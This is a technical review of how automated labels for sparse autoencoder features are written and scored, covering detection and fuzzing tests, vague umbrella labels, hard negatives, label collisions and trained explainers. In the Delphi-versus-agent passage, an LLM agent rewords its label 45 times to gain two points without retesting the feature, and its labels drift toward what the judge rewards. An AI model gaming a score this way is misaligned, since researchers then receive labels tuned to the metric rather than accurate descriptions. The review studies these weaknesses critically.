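The labelling model can nearly always fall back on a broad category. For example, one of the eight labels that Paulo and colleagues print starts with "Various nouns denoting sports, social groups, and objects". Such a label can be true of every passage the labelling model saw, so the model has followed its instructions even though a reader learns very little from the label.

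The scoring also gives an explainer no credit for abstaining. If the label is "no single pattern" and the judge rejects every passage because it has nothing to look for, the detection score is (0 + 1) / 2 = 0.5, the same as guessing. An umbrella label that leads the judge to accept 60% of the activating passages and 20% of the others scores (0.6 + 0.8) / 2 = 0.7. Paulo and colleagues suggest using scores as feedback for training explainers and tuning the pipeline. Such feedback would teach an explainer to give an umbrella label instead of admitting that it found no single pattern, unless the researcher scored refusals separately.

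*SAEVerbalizer* (Meng, Guo and colleagues, 2026) includes a small demonstration of how readily a model can merge two meanings. The researchers fine-tuned versions of Google's Gemma 3 to label a feature from its direction alone, without example passages. To get a label, they add the direction to the model's internal activations while it reads a fixed prompt, and the model completes the sentence "The target concept is:" in at most 15 tokens. When they added the directions of two features labeled "love and enthusiasm" and "coffee and its contexts" at once, the model wrote "love of coffee". For a feature for river names and one for overflowing, it wrote "river overflow".

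Meng and colleagues regard this as a sign that the model can combine meanings sensibly, and they may be right when both features are present at once. But a single mixed feature might be active on expressions of love and, separately, on coffee. The label "love of coffee" would be wrong about most of its activations, because the feature responds to either one alone. The cases illustrate this risk but don't measure it, because they are selected examples and adding two directions only imitates a mixed feature.

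### Labels for features with random parts

If explainers can find a label for almost anything, they should also do well on features that carry little learned meaning. Two groups have tested this.

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*, trained autoencoders on language models with random weights rather than weights learned from text, then labeled and scored the features with an open-source automated pipeline. Across several sizes of Pythia model, the features of random networks scored about as high for interpretability as those of trained networks.

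In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) kept the language model intact but froze either the reading weights or the writing weights of the autoencoder's features at random starting values. They trained the rest of the autoencoder on 500 million tokens.

| Baseline | What stays random | What training can still change |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen decoder | the directions that features write | which text activates each feature |
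| Soft-frozen decoder | the directions, to within a cosine similarity of 0.8 of their starting values | which text activates each feature, and small changes of direction |
| Frozen encoder | the directions that features read | the activation threshold and the directions that features write |

The main comparison used activations from the middle of Gemma 2 2B, with about 160 features active per token. On automated interpretability, scored by the methods of Paulo and colleagues, the baselines reached 0.87 and the fully trained autoencoder 0.90. The baselines were also close to the autoencoder on tests of how well individual features pick out known concepts (0.69 against 0.72) and of targeted edits to the model's behavior (0.73 against 0.72). The interpretability scores come from a single training run, so the gap of 0.03 could be smaller or larger in another.

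A good score is informative even though the explainer almost always produces a label. Randomly chosen labels do little better than guessing. A label that scores 0.87 must therefore predict the feature's activations much better than an arbitrary phrase would, so the explainer can't have invented the whole pattern.

More likely, these features do track something simple in the text. A network with random weights still turns each word into its own vector, and the vector for "lively" is usually more similar to that of another "lively" than to that of "Tuesday". An autoencoder can build a feature for "lively" from these vectors, and "the word 'lively'" would then be an accurate label, even though the network has learned nothing about language.

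The same point applies more strongly to the baselines of Korznikov and colleagues, because Gemma's activations come from a trained model that already represents similar passages in similar ways. In two of the three baselines, training can also still determine which text activates a feature, which is all an ordinary label describes. Even a random reading direction can pick out a group of related passages. The baselines are therefore weaker evidence that explainers are gullible than their name suggests. They may be more informative about autoencoders, since Korznikov and colleagues suspect that ordinary training also leaves many directions close to where they started.

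Both experiments undermine the inference that a label with a high score names a concept the network has learned and uses. They don't show how often an explainer writes a label for a feature with no describable pattern, because they report averages over features, and most of those features may have had a simple pattern.

### Whether the score can do the abstaining

A reasonable defense of an explainer that always answers is that researchers can use the judge's scores to discard bad labels afterward, since scoring takes little compute. Paulo and colleagues expect that some features have no simple description, and that the pipeline will give these features labels with poor scores. They rely on the same filtering for features that depend on more text than the 32-token passages show, which the explainer is likely to label incorrectly.

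The eight labels mentioned above offer some support. The clearest ones have high scores: a label about feminine pronouns and nouns indicating female presence got 0.95 on detection and 0.88 on fuzzing. Here are the three lowest on fuzzing:

| Label (shortened) | Detection | Fuzzing |
|---|---|---|
| proper and common nouns for people, places, ideas or concepts | 0.68 | 0.56 |
| various nouns for sports, social groups and objects | 0.70 | 0.57 |
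| verbs and phrases of necessity, ability, preparedness or opportunity | 0.63 | 0.59 |

These are also the vaguest of the eight labels, as the defense predicts. But two of the three have detection scores within 0.06 of the median for all labels (0.74) and well above the score for random labels (0.51), so a researcher who filtered on detection alone would need a fairly strict cut-off to remove them. Strict cut-offs cause other problems, which depend on how much unrelated activity a given score allows.

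A filter also needs scores that stay similar when the sample of passages changes. Van der Ben and colleagues drew five different sets of ten passages from each feature's 100 top-activating ones, and wrote and scored a new label for each set. They measured consistency with the intraclass correlation, the share of the variation in scores that comes from lasting differences between features, and count anything below 0.5 as poor. For detection it was 0.18 on a small model, Pythia-160M, and 0.07 on a larger one, Apertus-8B. The ten highest-scoring features in one draw overlapped with the ten highest in another about as often as expected by chance. Under these conditions, whether a feature passes the filter depends largely on which passages the researcher picked.

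Part of this instability comes from the small tests. Van der Ben and colleagues scored detection on ten activating passages and ten others. If a judge is right about 70% of the time, the standard error is about 0.10 with 20 passages and about 0.03 with the 200 that Paulo and colleagues used. A bigger test would make each label's score steadier, but a new draw of examples could still produce a different label.

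Another weakness of fuzzing, the measure on which the vague labels stood out most, was that its scores were sensitive to how a label was worded. When van der Ben and colleagues reworded labels while trying to keep their meaning, the intraclass correlation was only about 0.25 for fuzzing, compared with 0.82 or more for detection.

This defense also depends on somebody applying the filter. A label is easy to copy into a chart, a search tool or another paper without its score, so readers often see a confident phrase without the poor score attached to it. They would still see the warning if the label itself were "no single pattern". The filter also doesn't show why a label failed, so it removes features with two clear triggers along with those that have none.

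### A filter for umbrella terms and lists

Meng and colleagues needed clean labels to train their model, and Neuronpedia's existing labels were not good enough. They manually inspected 200 random features from an autoencoder on layer 31 of Gemma 3 27B. For 155 of them (77.5%), the top-activating examples showed no sufficiently coherent pattern. Of the other 45, they judged the label accurate for 23 (11.5% of the sample) and inaccurate for 22.

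The paper doesn't report how many of the 155 features had labels, so the 77.5% doesn't measure how often an explainer should have abstained. It is also far higher than the upper limit of 14 to 21 patternless features per 100 in *ScopeSAE*. The two studies examined different models and autoencoders, and only one first removed rarely active features, so the difference can't show whether GPT-4o was too lenient. It does show how much an estimate depends on which features are chosen and what counts as a pattern.

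Their filter uses Qwen3-30B-A3B, a model from 2025, as its judge. At the first stage the judge sees the label and up to 12 examples, with the most strongly activating token marked in each. It answers three separate questions:

- Does each example match the label?
- How consistent are the marked tokens with one another, ignoring the label? (1 to 5)
- How specific is the label? (1 to 5)

A label passes if both scores are at least 3 and at least 75% of the examples match. The stricter second stage uses eight examples, or fewer if fewer exist, and requires both scores to be at least 4 and seven of eight examples to match. The strictest test sets require both scores to be 5.

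The important addition is the question about consistency, which asks the judge whether there is a pattern before it considers how well the label fits. The explainer prompts in the earlier table mostly leave this out. The instructions on specificity then cover the kinds of label the explainer usually falls back on. A vague umbrella term gets a 2, and labels such as "sentence endings" can't score higher unless the marked tokens share something more concrete that the label names. A list of unrelated things, or "grab bag", gets a 1 at the second stage, even if every example matches something on the list.

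On layer 31, the filter kept labels for an estimated 5% to 10% of the autoencoder's 262,000 features, close to the share that the hand inspection found acceptable. The estimate is possible because Meng and colleagues used the largest of three training-set sizes that the surviving labels allowed. After setting aside 2,200 labels for testing, they could fill a training set of 12,000 but not one of 24,000, so between about 14,000 and 26,000 labels survived. On layer 16, at least 19% survived. The researchers checked 50 surviving labels by hand and found them generally consistent with the examples, but they give no error rate.

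The filter is also a form of abstention, and a much stricter one than a low detection score. It rejects "Socrates or Los Angeles" for combining unrelated things, even when the feature responds to exactly those two. That is reasonable for training data, but a public catalog that used the same rule would lose some accurate labels.

The ability to decline doesn't carry over to the trained model, either. It was trained only on features with one clear pattern and a matching label, so it had no examples of what to write for other features.

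The filter also relies on the same narrow evidence as the explainer, since it keeps only the 12 examples that activate a feature most strongly. For the "buffer" and Buffy feature, the judge would probably find these examples consistent and the label about buffers specific, without considering Buffy.

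## How a vague label can earn a high score

A detection test scores a label on how well it separates passages that activate a feature from passages that don't. The inactive passages usually come from random text, which rarely contains anything close to what the feature responds to. A label that is far too broad therefore makes few mistakes on them, and it can outscore an accurate label that misses some of the feature's activations.

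### A feature active on one passage in a thousand

Suppose a feature is active on 1,000 of a million passages and has two candidate labels. The narrow label matches 90% of the activating passages and 0.01% of the others. The umbrella label matches all the activating passages and 5% of the others.

| | Narrow label | Umbrella label |
|---|---|---|
| Activating passages that match | 900 | 1,000 |
| Other passages that match | about 100 | 49,950 |
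| Coverage | 90% | 100% |
| Precision | 90% | 2% |
| Accuracy with equal numbers of active and inactive passages | 0.95 | 0.975 |

The accuracies are (0.90 + 0.9999) / 2 ≈ 0.950 and (1.00 + 0.95) / 2 = 0.975. The umbrella label scores higher, but 98% of the passages it matches don't activate the feature.

On a test with equal numbers, a percentage point of coverage counts as much as a percentage point of other text. In the million passages, a point of coverage is 10 passages and a point of other text is 9,990. The umbrella label gains ten points of coverage and loses five points on other text, so it comes out ahead on the test and far behind in practice. In general, if a feature is active on a share *r* of passages, and a label matches a share *c* of those and a share *m* of the rest,

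precision = *rc* / (*rc* + (1 − *r*)*m*)

The problem is worst for rare features. If the feature were active on 1 passage in 10, the umbrella label would have a precision of 69%. A rate of 1 in 1,000 isn't unusual. With passages of 32 tokens, about 30% of the units in the large autoencoder that Paulo and colleagues sampled were active on at most 1 passage in about 1,500.

A vague label outscores the narrow label only if it covers everything the feature responds to but matches less than about 10% of random text. "Text about programming" could easily be such a label. A label that matched 30% of random text would score 0.85 at best, which is lower than the narrow label's score, and some very broad labels do score badly in practice.

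A researcher could calculate precision from the balanced test's results, but this requires a very accurate estimate of *m*, the share of inactive passages that match the label. If none of 100 random inactive passages match, *m* could still be as high as 3%, using the usual 95% limit. For a feature active on 1 passage in 1,000, a label with full coverage would then have a precision of only about 3%. If *m* were 0.1%, the label's precision would be 50%, and a test would need around 10,000 inactive passages to find ten matches. That is a hundred times as many as Paulo and colleagues use, and the judge has to read every one.

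The judge's mistakes add to the difficulty. If it wrongly accepted 1% of unrelated passages, a perfect label for this feature would appear to have 9% precision.

### Passages that resemble the activating ones

A more practical solution is to test labels on hard negatives, passages that resemble the activating ones but don't activate the feature. Suppose the umbrella label matches 60% of these and the narrow label matches 1%. If all the inactive passages are hard negatives, the umbrella label scores 0.70 and the narrow one 0.945. Even ten hard negatives among 100 inactive passages reverse the order, putting the narrow label slightly ahead, at 0.9495 to 0.9475.

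Ma, Pfrommer and Sojoudi (2025), in *Revising and Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Feature Explanations*, consider existing labels often too broad and think they neglect polysemanticity. They therefore choose inactive sentences that are similar to the active ones, and report that these are better at proving labels wrong and expose biases in existing methods. McCann (2026), in *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability*, identifies the main bias as a recall bias, which this report calls a bias toward coverage.

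They also propose two changes to the explainer, which they say improve the labels. One is a structured format that builds a label from components, and the other is a tree-based procedure that refines a label over several rounds. The format matters because hard negatives alone can simply replace one wrong label with another. Take the imaginary feature that responds to Socrates and Los Angeles, and suppose that each trigger accounts for half of its activations:

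| Label | Accuracy against random text | Accuracy against hard negatives |
|---|---|---|
| "Socrates" | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| "Famous people and places" (assumed to match 5% of random text and 80% of hard negatives) | 0.975 | 0.60 |
| "Socrates or Los Angeles" | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Including passages about Plato and San Diego in the test lowers the umbrella label's score below that of "Socrates", even though "Socrates" fails to explain half of the activations. An explainer that can name only one concept must choose between a label that is too broad and one that leaves out a trigger. A component-based label could name both triggers and would score highest on either test.

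Hard negatives also make scores more difficult to interpret. A score of 0.70 against very similar passages could be better than 0.90 against random ones, so scores from tests with different negatives aren't comparable. The scores also don't measure a label's precision on ordinary text, which contains far fewer near misses than the test. And if the passages are too similar, no short phrase can separate them, as with the tackle and the defensive end in the football example.

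The search for counterexamples can also start from the passages that activate a feature. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (Ma et al., 2026) does this for features that seem to represent reasoning, and reports versions of the top-activating reasoning passages that suppress such a feature. The results suggest that autoencoders can favor simpler patterns that merely occur alongside reasoning. "Reasoning" would then be too broad a label for what triggers the feature, and random text would be unlikely to contain the cases that show this.

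### Tests that a rule can pass without the label

The way the software builds the test makes some inactive passages easy to recognize. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (Chen, 2026) examined 1,001 stored fuzzing tests of 500 random GPT-2 Small features on Neuronpedia. Each activating passage is a 17-token window, and in 91.3% of them the strongest activation is on the ninth token, the center. The software marks active tokens in these passages, so it nearly always marks the center. In the inactive passages it marks tokens at sampled positions, which almost never include the center.

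A rule that answers yes whenever the center token is marked, without using the label or the text, scores 0.979. The language models that judged the same tests with the label averaged 0.838.

The size of this loophole depends on how differently the marks fall in the two groups. Chen shows that a rule that uses only the marks can score at most

½(1 + *TV*)

where *TV*, the total variation distance, is 0 if the marks follow the same distribution in active and inactive passages and 1 if the two distributions don't overlap at all. Placing marks in the inactive passages according to the same distribution as in the active ones would reduce every such rule to 0.5. Chen derives this fix but has not built it.

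One weakness of the result is that Neuronpedia didn't store the marks, so Chen had to rebuild them from the software's code and infer which version had produced them. If the marks in inactive passages fell uniformly at random, the center rule would score 0.880, which isn't clearly better than the judges. But a rule that counts the marks and ignores their positions scores 0.969. The judges rarely followed the center cue in the few cases where it pointed to the wrong answer (16 per judge), so the loophole probably did not produce their scores. The loophole still makes a score of 0.838 on such a test poor evidence that a label is good. Detection avoids this cue because its passages have no marks.

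Simulation has a weakness that benefits vague labels more directly. Take two passages of four tokens, with activations of 0, 0, 8, 0 in one and 0, 0, 0, 0 in the other. A judge that guesses 1 for every token in the active passage and 0 for every token in the other gets a correlation of 0.38, even though its guesses don't identify which token activates the feature. A label that gives only the general topic of the active passage could be enough to get that score.

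Chen gives *η* as the highest possible score for a judge that makes the same guess for every token in a passage, where *η*² is the share of the variation in activations that lies between passages. In the example, *η*² is 8/56, so *η* is 0.38. For 400 of the GPT-2 XL neurons that OpenAI labeled, guessing each passage's true average activation scored 0.288, while GPT-4's simulations from the labels scored 0.160. OpenAI's test mixes top-activating passages with random ones, which makes the differences between passages large. EleutherAI had already warned that simulation tends to favor coverage.

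Chen suggests always reporting a score alongside that of the best rule that ignores the label. Another useful comparison is the score after shuffling the labels between features. In simulations on natural text cut at random points, a commercial model called Jev scored 0.331 with the real labels and 0.013 with shuffled ones, so the labels contain information about the features.

### Silence on text that fits

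A feature can also stay inactive on text that is almost indistinguishable from text that activates it. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) tested for this without labels in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*. For each feature, they collected 15 activating excerpts, each consisting of an active token and the ten tokens on either side. They had GPT-4.1-mini write ten new texts with the same properties, and they call the share that activated the feature its sensitivity. In their illustration, excerpts about watermelon lead to new texts about a sorbet recipe and a craving during pregnancy.

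Researchers drew 10,000 features from an autoencoder with a million units on Gemma 2 2B, of which 2,061 were suitable for a sensitivity test. Most were highly sensitive. But of the 1,347 that scored at least 0.9 on an automated interpretability test, 82 (6%) were active on no more than half of the new texts, and 23 (2%) on no more than a fifth.

When a feature has low sensitivity, its label has low precision. If the label is "watermelon" and the feature is active on only half of the new texts about watermelon, the label's precision on those texts is 0.5. Tian and colleagues describe their measure as the result a perfect label would get, meaning one exact enough to produce indistinguishable examples and no broader. Ordinary labels should do worse. In preliminary experiments, adding automated labels to the prompt made the new texts less likely to activate the feature, and the researchers suspect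 that some labels were too general.

Detection barely penalizes a vague label. If a feature is active on 1 passage in 1,000, and another 1 in 1,000 look just like those but leave it inactive, a label that covers both kinds has a precision of 0.5 but an expected accuracy of 0.9995. A test with 100 random inactive passages has only about a 10% chance of including any of the lookalikes. This helps explain why sensitivity and the interpretability score had a rank correlation of only 0.24.

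To check that the new texts were similar to a feature's activating excerpts, the researchers showed people those excerpts next to another text without revealing where it came from. People judged the 62 texts that had failed to activate their feature "indistinguishable" from the excerpts 79% of the time, compared with 83% for 24 real activating excerpts. They judged only one of the 62 unrelated. All the features in this check had interpretability scores of at least 0.9, so the result may not extend to features that are harder to understand.

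This check rules out careless writing by GPT-4.1-mini as the main explanation, but two others remain. The feature may have arbitrary gaps, such as those caused by absorption, where a more specific feature fires in its place on some inputs. Or it may depend on a condition that people didn't notice. A short phrase could repair the label in the second case by stating the condition, but it couldn't hold the long list of exceptions needed in the first.

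Larger autoencoders had less sensitive features. In Gemma Scope, Google's public collection of autoencoders for its Gemma models, average sensitivity was between 0.92 and 0.94 with 65,000 units, and between 0.85 and 0.87 with a million. The average feature therefore stayed inactive on roughly twice as much of the similar text. Sensitivity also fell with size in smaller autoencoders of seven designs, including Matryoshka autoencoders, which are meant to reduce the problems of large dictionaries.

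These averages cover only some of the features. Tian and colleagues required each feature to have 15 activating excerpts in 2 million tokens, and at least 90% of its excerpts to still activate it when shortened. These requirements removed 51% of features from the Gemma Scope autoencoders with 65,000 units and 79% from those with a million. Rare features and those that need a long context are mostly missing, and they may be harder to label.

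### Training an explainer on activations

If text written from a label often fails to activate the feature, a researcher can use the failures to improve the label. *SAEExplainer* (He, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) trains a model to label features from their directions, starting with existing labels from Neuronpedia. The model then writes several candidate labels for each feature, and another model writes texts to fit each candidate. The researchers run those texts through the network and train the first model to prefer the label whose texts activate the feature most strongly over a plausible label that does less well. They go through this process twice.

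They also propose a measure of specificity. They average the feature's activation over the samples that activate it strongly and over those that activate it weakly, and take the difference. A second measure, generative accuracy, checks whether a model can use the label to write text that activates the feature. These are the results for one layer of Gemma 2 9b:

| Source of the labels | Strong samples | Weak samples | Difference | Generative accuracy (%) |
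|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neuronpedia's default (GPT-4o-mini) | 50.13 | 1.42 | 48.71 | 27.77 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 69.01 | 0.99 | 68.02 | 49.43 |
| GPT-5 | 72.46 | 1.42 | 71.04 | 49.33 |
| SAEExplainer | 75.49 | 1.19 | 74.30 | 54.50 |

The difference is a weak measure of specificity. SAEExplainer improves on the default labels by 25.59, and 25.36 of that comes from the strong samples. The measure therefore mostly reflects how strongly the best texts activate the feature, and a label could score well even if much of the text that fits it had no effect. The training reward has the same weakness. It uses only the highest activation among a label's texts, so one success is enough even if the other texts fail.

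Generative accuracy is closer to precision, and the labels score low on it despite their fluency. He and colleagues tested three models at two layers each. The default labels scored between 16% and 38%, and SAEExplainer's scored between 27% and 58%. The GPT-5 and Claude labels mostly fell in between, so a stronger explainer helped considerably but didn't solve the problem.

In one of the paper's examples, Neuronpedia's label for a Gemma 2 9b feature is about coding syntax and web development. A text written from that label, which gave instructions for an HTML template, didn't activate the feature at all. SAEExplainer's label named the programming language Dart and some of its libraries, and a text written from it produced an activation of 135.54, above the highest value Neuronpedia had recorded (80.589). But text about Dart may well fit the broader label too, and programming is rare enough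 in random web text that a detection test might not penalize that label much.

GPT-5 labeled a feature in Llama 3.1 8B "third-person singular present-tense verbs ending in '-s'". SAEExplainer's label described film titles containing the word "Hates". "Hates" fits GPT-5's label, but so do "checks" and "signs", and the feature was inactive on a sentence with those verbs.

He and colleagues chose these cases to show their method at its best. The LessWrong forum post *automating interpretability with agents 2* describes a less selective check of the first 50 features of a Gemma 2 autoencoder, labeled with Delphi. It counts 38% of the labels as failures. Some were too broad or too narrow, but others were factually wrong, were unreadable, or described what triggers a feature that is really about the model's output, so fewer than 38% were too vague.

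The difficulty also depends on the layer. On Gemma 2 9b, SAEExplainer's scores were highest about 30% of the way through the network and dipped in the middle. In later layers, its score for describing triggers recovered to above 80%, while its score for describing effects on the output kept falling. Most of the checks described here cover a single layer, so they may give poor estimates for the whole network. Ma and colleagues also examine how the complexity and polysemanticity of features change from layer to layer.

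### One label for many features

A vague label can also fit many features. McCann calls this descriptive collision and measures it in 722 features of Gemma 2 2B and Pythia 70M that people had labeled for Sparse Feature Circuits. The 722 features have only 235 different labels, and 82.1% share a label with at least one other feature. The label "plural nouns" appears 101 times, on features from 18 layers and four kinds of model component.

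Identifying one of 722 features takes log₂ 722, or 9.50 bits, of information. A label provides 6.65 bits on average, so 2.85 bits are lost. Someone who knows only the label must still choose, on average, among the equivalent of about seven equally likely features (2^2.85 ≈ 7.2).

These numbers probably overstate the problem for features in general. Of the 15 most common labels, 13 concern singular and plural forms, for example "plural animate nouns" and "promotes singular verbs". Those 13 labels cover 307 features, 43% of the collection. This could be because the project mainly labeled features that matter for grammatical agreement, and McCann acknowledges that the Gemma features are concentrated in one conceptual area. But even without those labels, 286 of the remaining 415 features (69%) share a label with another feature, so grammatical number doesn't fully explain the repeated labels.

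McCann's counts also don't quite add up. The paper gives 470 labeled features for Gemma and 277 for Pythia, with one duplicate, which would leave 746 rather than 722.

Some of these shared labels may be harmless. Of the 106 labels that appear more than once, 60 appear in at least two layers. Several layers could each have a feature for plural nouns, and "plural nouns" would be an accurate label for all of them. It would mislead only readers who thought they were the same feature, or who thought "the plural noun feature" referred to a particular one.

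McCann also proves that detection scores can't reveal collisions. If two features have the same label and are active on exactly the same test passages, they get the same score. This is true almost by definition, since the score depends on nothing else. The proof covers only the least troubling case, in which the label describes both features' activations equally well.

The more troubling case is two features that share a label but are active on different text. The label must then have imperfect coverage or precision for at least one of them. The annotators' notes suggest that this happened, because they describe some of the "plural nouns" features as active in algebra contexts, in scientific contexts or mainly in object position. For a feature active only on plural nouns in algebra, "plural nouns" has low precision, and testing the label on hard negatives such as plural nouns in recipes would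 show this. Much of the collision problem therefore comes from broad labels.

McCann's proposed discrimination score uses other features to find such passages. For each feature *f*, one finds the *k* features most similar to it, measured by the number of texts on which both are active divided by the number on which at least one is. For each similar feature *g*, one collects pairs of texts, *t*⁺ on which only *f* is active and *t*⁻ on which only *g* is. The judge receives the label of *f* and estimates the probability that *f* is active on each text. The score is the share of pairs for which

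*J*(*t*⁺, label) > *J*(*t*⁻, label)

averaged over the similar features. If *f* is active on plural nouns in algebra and *g* on plural nouns in biology, the label "plural nouns" gives the judge no reason to prefer either text, and the score should be around 0.5. "Plural nouns in algebra" should score close to 1.

The formula needs two fixes. Its strict inequality gives no credit when a judge assigns both texts the same probability, so a vague label could score well below 0.5 unless ties count as half. And if two features are active on exactly the same texts, no pairs exist, so the score is undefined in the case that McCann's proof covers.

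McCann expects the test to take about 32 times as much computation as a detection score, using eight similar features and four pairs of passages for each. Those 32 pairs contain 64 passages, fewer than the 200 in Paulo and colleagues' detection test, so McCann seems to count a detection score as a single question to the judge. McCann hasn't tried the method on real labels.

A proposal that takes less compute is to divide a label's detection score by the number of features that share the label. A "plural nouns" feature with a score of 0.95 would then get 0.0094. This penalizes accurate labels in larger collections, since labeling more layers would lower their scores. An explainer could also avoid the penalty by changing a word, because "plural nouns" and "plural NPs" (noun phrases) count as different labels.

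McCann argues that labels written by language models must collide at least as often as those written by people, but didn't test this. In related work, he and colleagues took 2,000 features from one layer of Llama 3.1 8B and compared the similarity of the features' directions with the similarity in meaning of their labels. Their measure of how often different features get similar labels was 15.92% for Neuronpedia's default labels, 6.66% for those from Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 3.74% for SAEExplainer's. For example, Neuronpedia describes one feature as technical terms related to web development and a very different one as technical terms related to databases. SAEExplainer's labels mention page styling for the first and code that fills or migrates a database for the second.

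Because this measure compares meanings, it also counts labels that differ only in wording, which McCann's exact matching misses. But it doesn't check whether the extra detail in a label is correct, and irrelevant specifics would also make a label look more distinctive. The measure is therefore useful only alongside a test of whether the feature is active on text that fits those specifics.

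## Choosing between a specific label and one that covers every activation

Choosing which examples to give an explainer often involves a tradeoff between precision and coverage. An explainer given only top-activating examples tends to write a narrow label, because the passages that activate a feature most strongly usually resemble one another. That label can fit all of them and still miss the weaker activations. An explainer given passages from the feature's whole activation range has a more varied set to describe, and a label broad enough to fit them all usually fits a lot of other text too.

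Neither kind of sample shows the explainer where the feature stops being active. *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) gives the example of a feature that is active on "Tom" only after "Hello". If "Tom" always follows "Hello" in the sampled text, the explainer will probably write a label about "Tom" in general. The label will then get a perfect score, because the test passages come from the same text.

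The same paper describes an informal check of how common such labels are. Language models turned some features' labels into regular expressions, search patterns that a computer can match exactly, and the researchers compared the matches with the features' activations. They scored each label by F1, the harmonic mean of precision and coverage, which is high only if both are high. About half of the labels scored at least 99.5 out of 100, and the rest were too broad to varying degrees. Search patterns capture phrases much more easily than topics, so these proportions may not hold for features with broad subjects.

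### Strong examples or the whole range

Paulo and colleagues measured how the examples given to the explainer affect its labels for more than 500 features. They tested each label on 100 activating passages, spread evenly over ten levels of activation strength, and 100 inactive ones. The table gives median scores. For the embedding score, a small model turns the label and each passage into vectors. The score measures how well the similarity between label and passage ranks activating passages above inactive ones.

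| Examples the explainer saw | Detection | Fuzzing | Embedding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top-activating only | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.70 |
| Random activating passages | 0.74 | 0.76 | 0.66 |
| Equal numbers from each level of strength | 0.74 | 0.77 | 0.68 |

The differences are small, and they are reversed on the embedding score. The difference in detection medians is small partly because two larger effects offset each other. With labels from top-activating examples, the judge was better at rejecting inactive passages but worse at recognizing activating ones, especially the weakest. Its accuracy also fell on weak activations with the other labels, but by less.

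Invented numbers show how this can happen, and why the choice of test passages matters:

| Label written from | Coverage, all strengths | Coverage, strongest tenth | Inactive passages rejected | Score, all strengths | Score, strongest tenth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top-activating examples | 0.52 | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.72 | 0.935 |
| The whole range | 0.64 | 0.80 | 0.84 | 0.74 | 0.82 |

A researcher who tested labels only on the strongest activations would prefer the narrow label by a wide margin and never see that it misses almost half of the feature's activity. Paulo and colleagues make this criticism of earlier evaluations, which often wrote labels from top-activating examples and then tested them on a small part of the activation range.

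The paper's appendix gives an example of each approach failing. For the "buffer" and Buffy feature, the label from the whole range beat the label about separation and protection on fuzzing as well as detection, by 0.95 to 0.80. For the food feature, the label from the top-activating examples did better. It was about food and scored 0.89 on detection. The label from the whole range was about words that come before or after prepositions, articles and words for possession or quantity, and it scored 0.54.

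The weak activations in the food example were not random, though the example is often used as a warning that weak activations confuse an explainer. The test drew activating passages evenly from all ten levels. The score of 0.89 is the average of coverage and correct rejection, so coverage was at least 0.78 even if the judge rejected every inactive passage. Most of the weaker passages were therefore recognizably about food. The explainer probably focused on the marked words, many of which may have been ordinary function words, and missed the passages' shared subject.

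Showing the explainer more passages doesn't remove the problem. The median detection score was 0.71 with 10 passages, 0.74 with 40 and 0.73 with 60.

### Delphi, an agent and human experts

Parkhamchuk and Payne, whose forum post reported the 38% failure rate in the previous section, looked at the same trade-off from the reader's side. They wanted a label to account for most of a feature's activations, survive attempts to break it, have clear boundaries, state any clear effect the feature has on the model's output, and take no more than one or two brief sentences. The length limit often conflicts with the other requirements.

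Of the 50 Delphi labels they checked, 19 failed at least one requirement:

| Reason for failure | Labels | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Too broad or too narrow | 7 | a label that listed tokens and missed a pattern involving paragraph breaks |
| Missed that the feature is mainly about the model's output | 7 | a feature that anticipates words related to applications |
| Factually wrong | 2 | "short substrings", for a feature active on tokens ending in "u" |
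| Unclear or too long | 3 | 89 words on days and times, for a feature about the timing of formal events |

The researchers then built an agent to repair these faults. It could look up weak activations, write sentences meant to break its own hypothesis, strengthen the feature while the model wrote text, and score its drafts. They also asked experts in interpretability to write labels using Neuronpedia, where they could test prompts and steer the model. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from Anthropic, ran the agent, wrote the Delphi labels and judged all three sets. These are the average scores on 27 features from one layer of Gemma 2 2B:

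| Measure | Experts | Agent | Delphi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | 58.0% | 80.9% | 85.1% |
| Fuzzing | 58.9% | 76.5% | 78.8% |
| Embedding | 85.9% | 87.5% | 87.5% |
| Average of the three | 67.6% | 81.6% | 83.8% |
| Features with the best score | 1 | 13 | 13 |

The post's summary compares the experts' 58% with 82% for the agent and 84% for Delphi, but the 58% is a detection score and the others are averages over three measures. The experts trailed Delphi by 27 points on detection and by 16 on the three-measure average.

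The agent cost between $0.39 and $1.70 per feature, roughly 2,000 to 8,500 times the prices Paulo and colleagues give for writing labels, although the agent's price includes its own testing. It did not improve on Delphi's scores. However, Parkhamchuk and Payne report that its labels were usually shorter and easier to read, and that it corrected clear errors on some features. For example, Delphi had labeled one feature as responding to the preposition "on", but the feature actually responds to nouns about television.

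As the researchers revised the agent's instructions, its labels also came to resemble Delphi's, because such labels scored well. On one feature, the agent reworded its label 45 times in a row for a gain of two percentage points, without testing the feature again. It rarely strengthened features to find their effects, since a label about effects doesn't help a judge with detection or fuzzing.

The clearest example of the trade-off is a feature that Delphi labeled "The phrase 'so far'". That label scored 97.5% on detection. The expert's label, which said that the feature is active on "so" or "thus" in "so far" or "thus far" and on "to" in "to date", scored 59%.

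Short, broad labels did not always score best. "Month names in temporal contexts" scored 95% on detection and 99% on fuzzing, while "function words in narrative text" scored 39% and 68% on a different feature. Month names are uncommon and easy to spot, but function words occur in nearly every English passage, so a judge can hardly use a label about them to tell which passages activate the feature. Paulo and colleagues found a similar pattern for a feature labeled as verbs that link a subject to additional information. The label scored 0.90 on fuzzing, because the judge could tell which marked words were linking verbs, but 0.43 on detection.

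### Whether the feature or the judge limits the score

Parkhamchuk and Payne suggest that the features themselves limit how high the scores can go. On this view, many features have no clean one-sentence description because of splitting, absorption and mixed triggers, so better labeling can't help much. They call the evidence weak.

Part of that evidence comes from sorting the 27 features by the share of total activation that falls on the single most common token. The best of the three labels averaged 91.6% among the five most concentrated features and 76.7% among the five least concentrated, so features with scattered triggers were harder for everyone to label. But the best of three attempts is only a lower limit on what a label could achieve. The researchers also report that a simple script, which tried several labeling strategies and kept the highest-scoring result, beat both Delphi and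 the agent, so neither can have reached the highest possible score on average.

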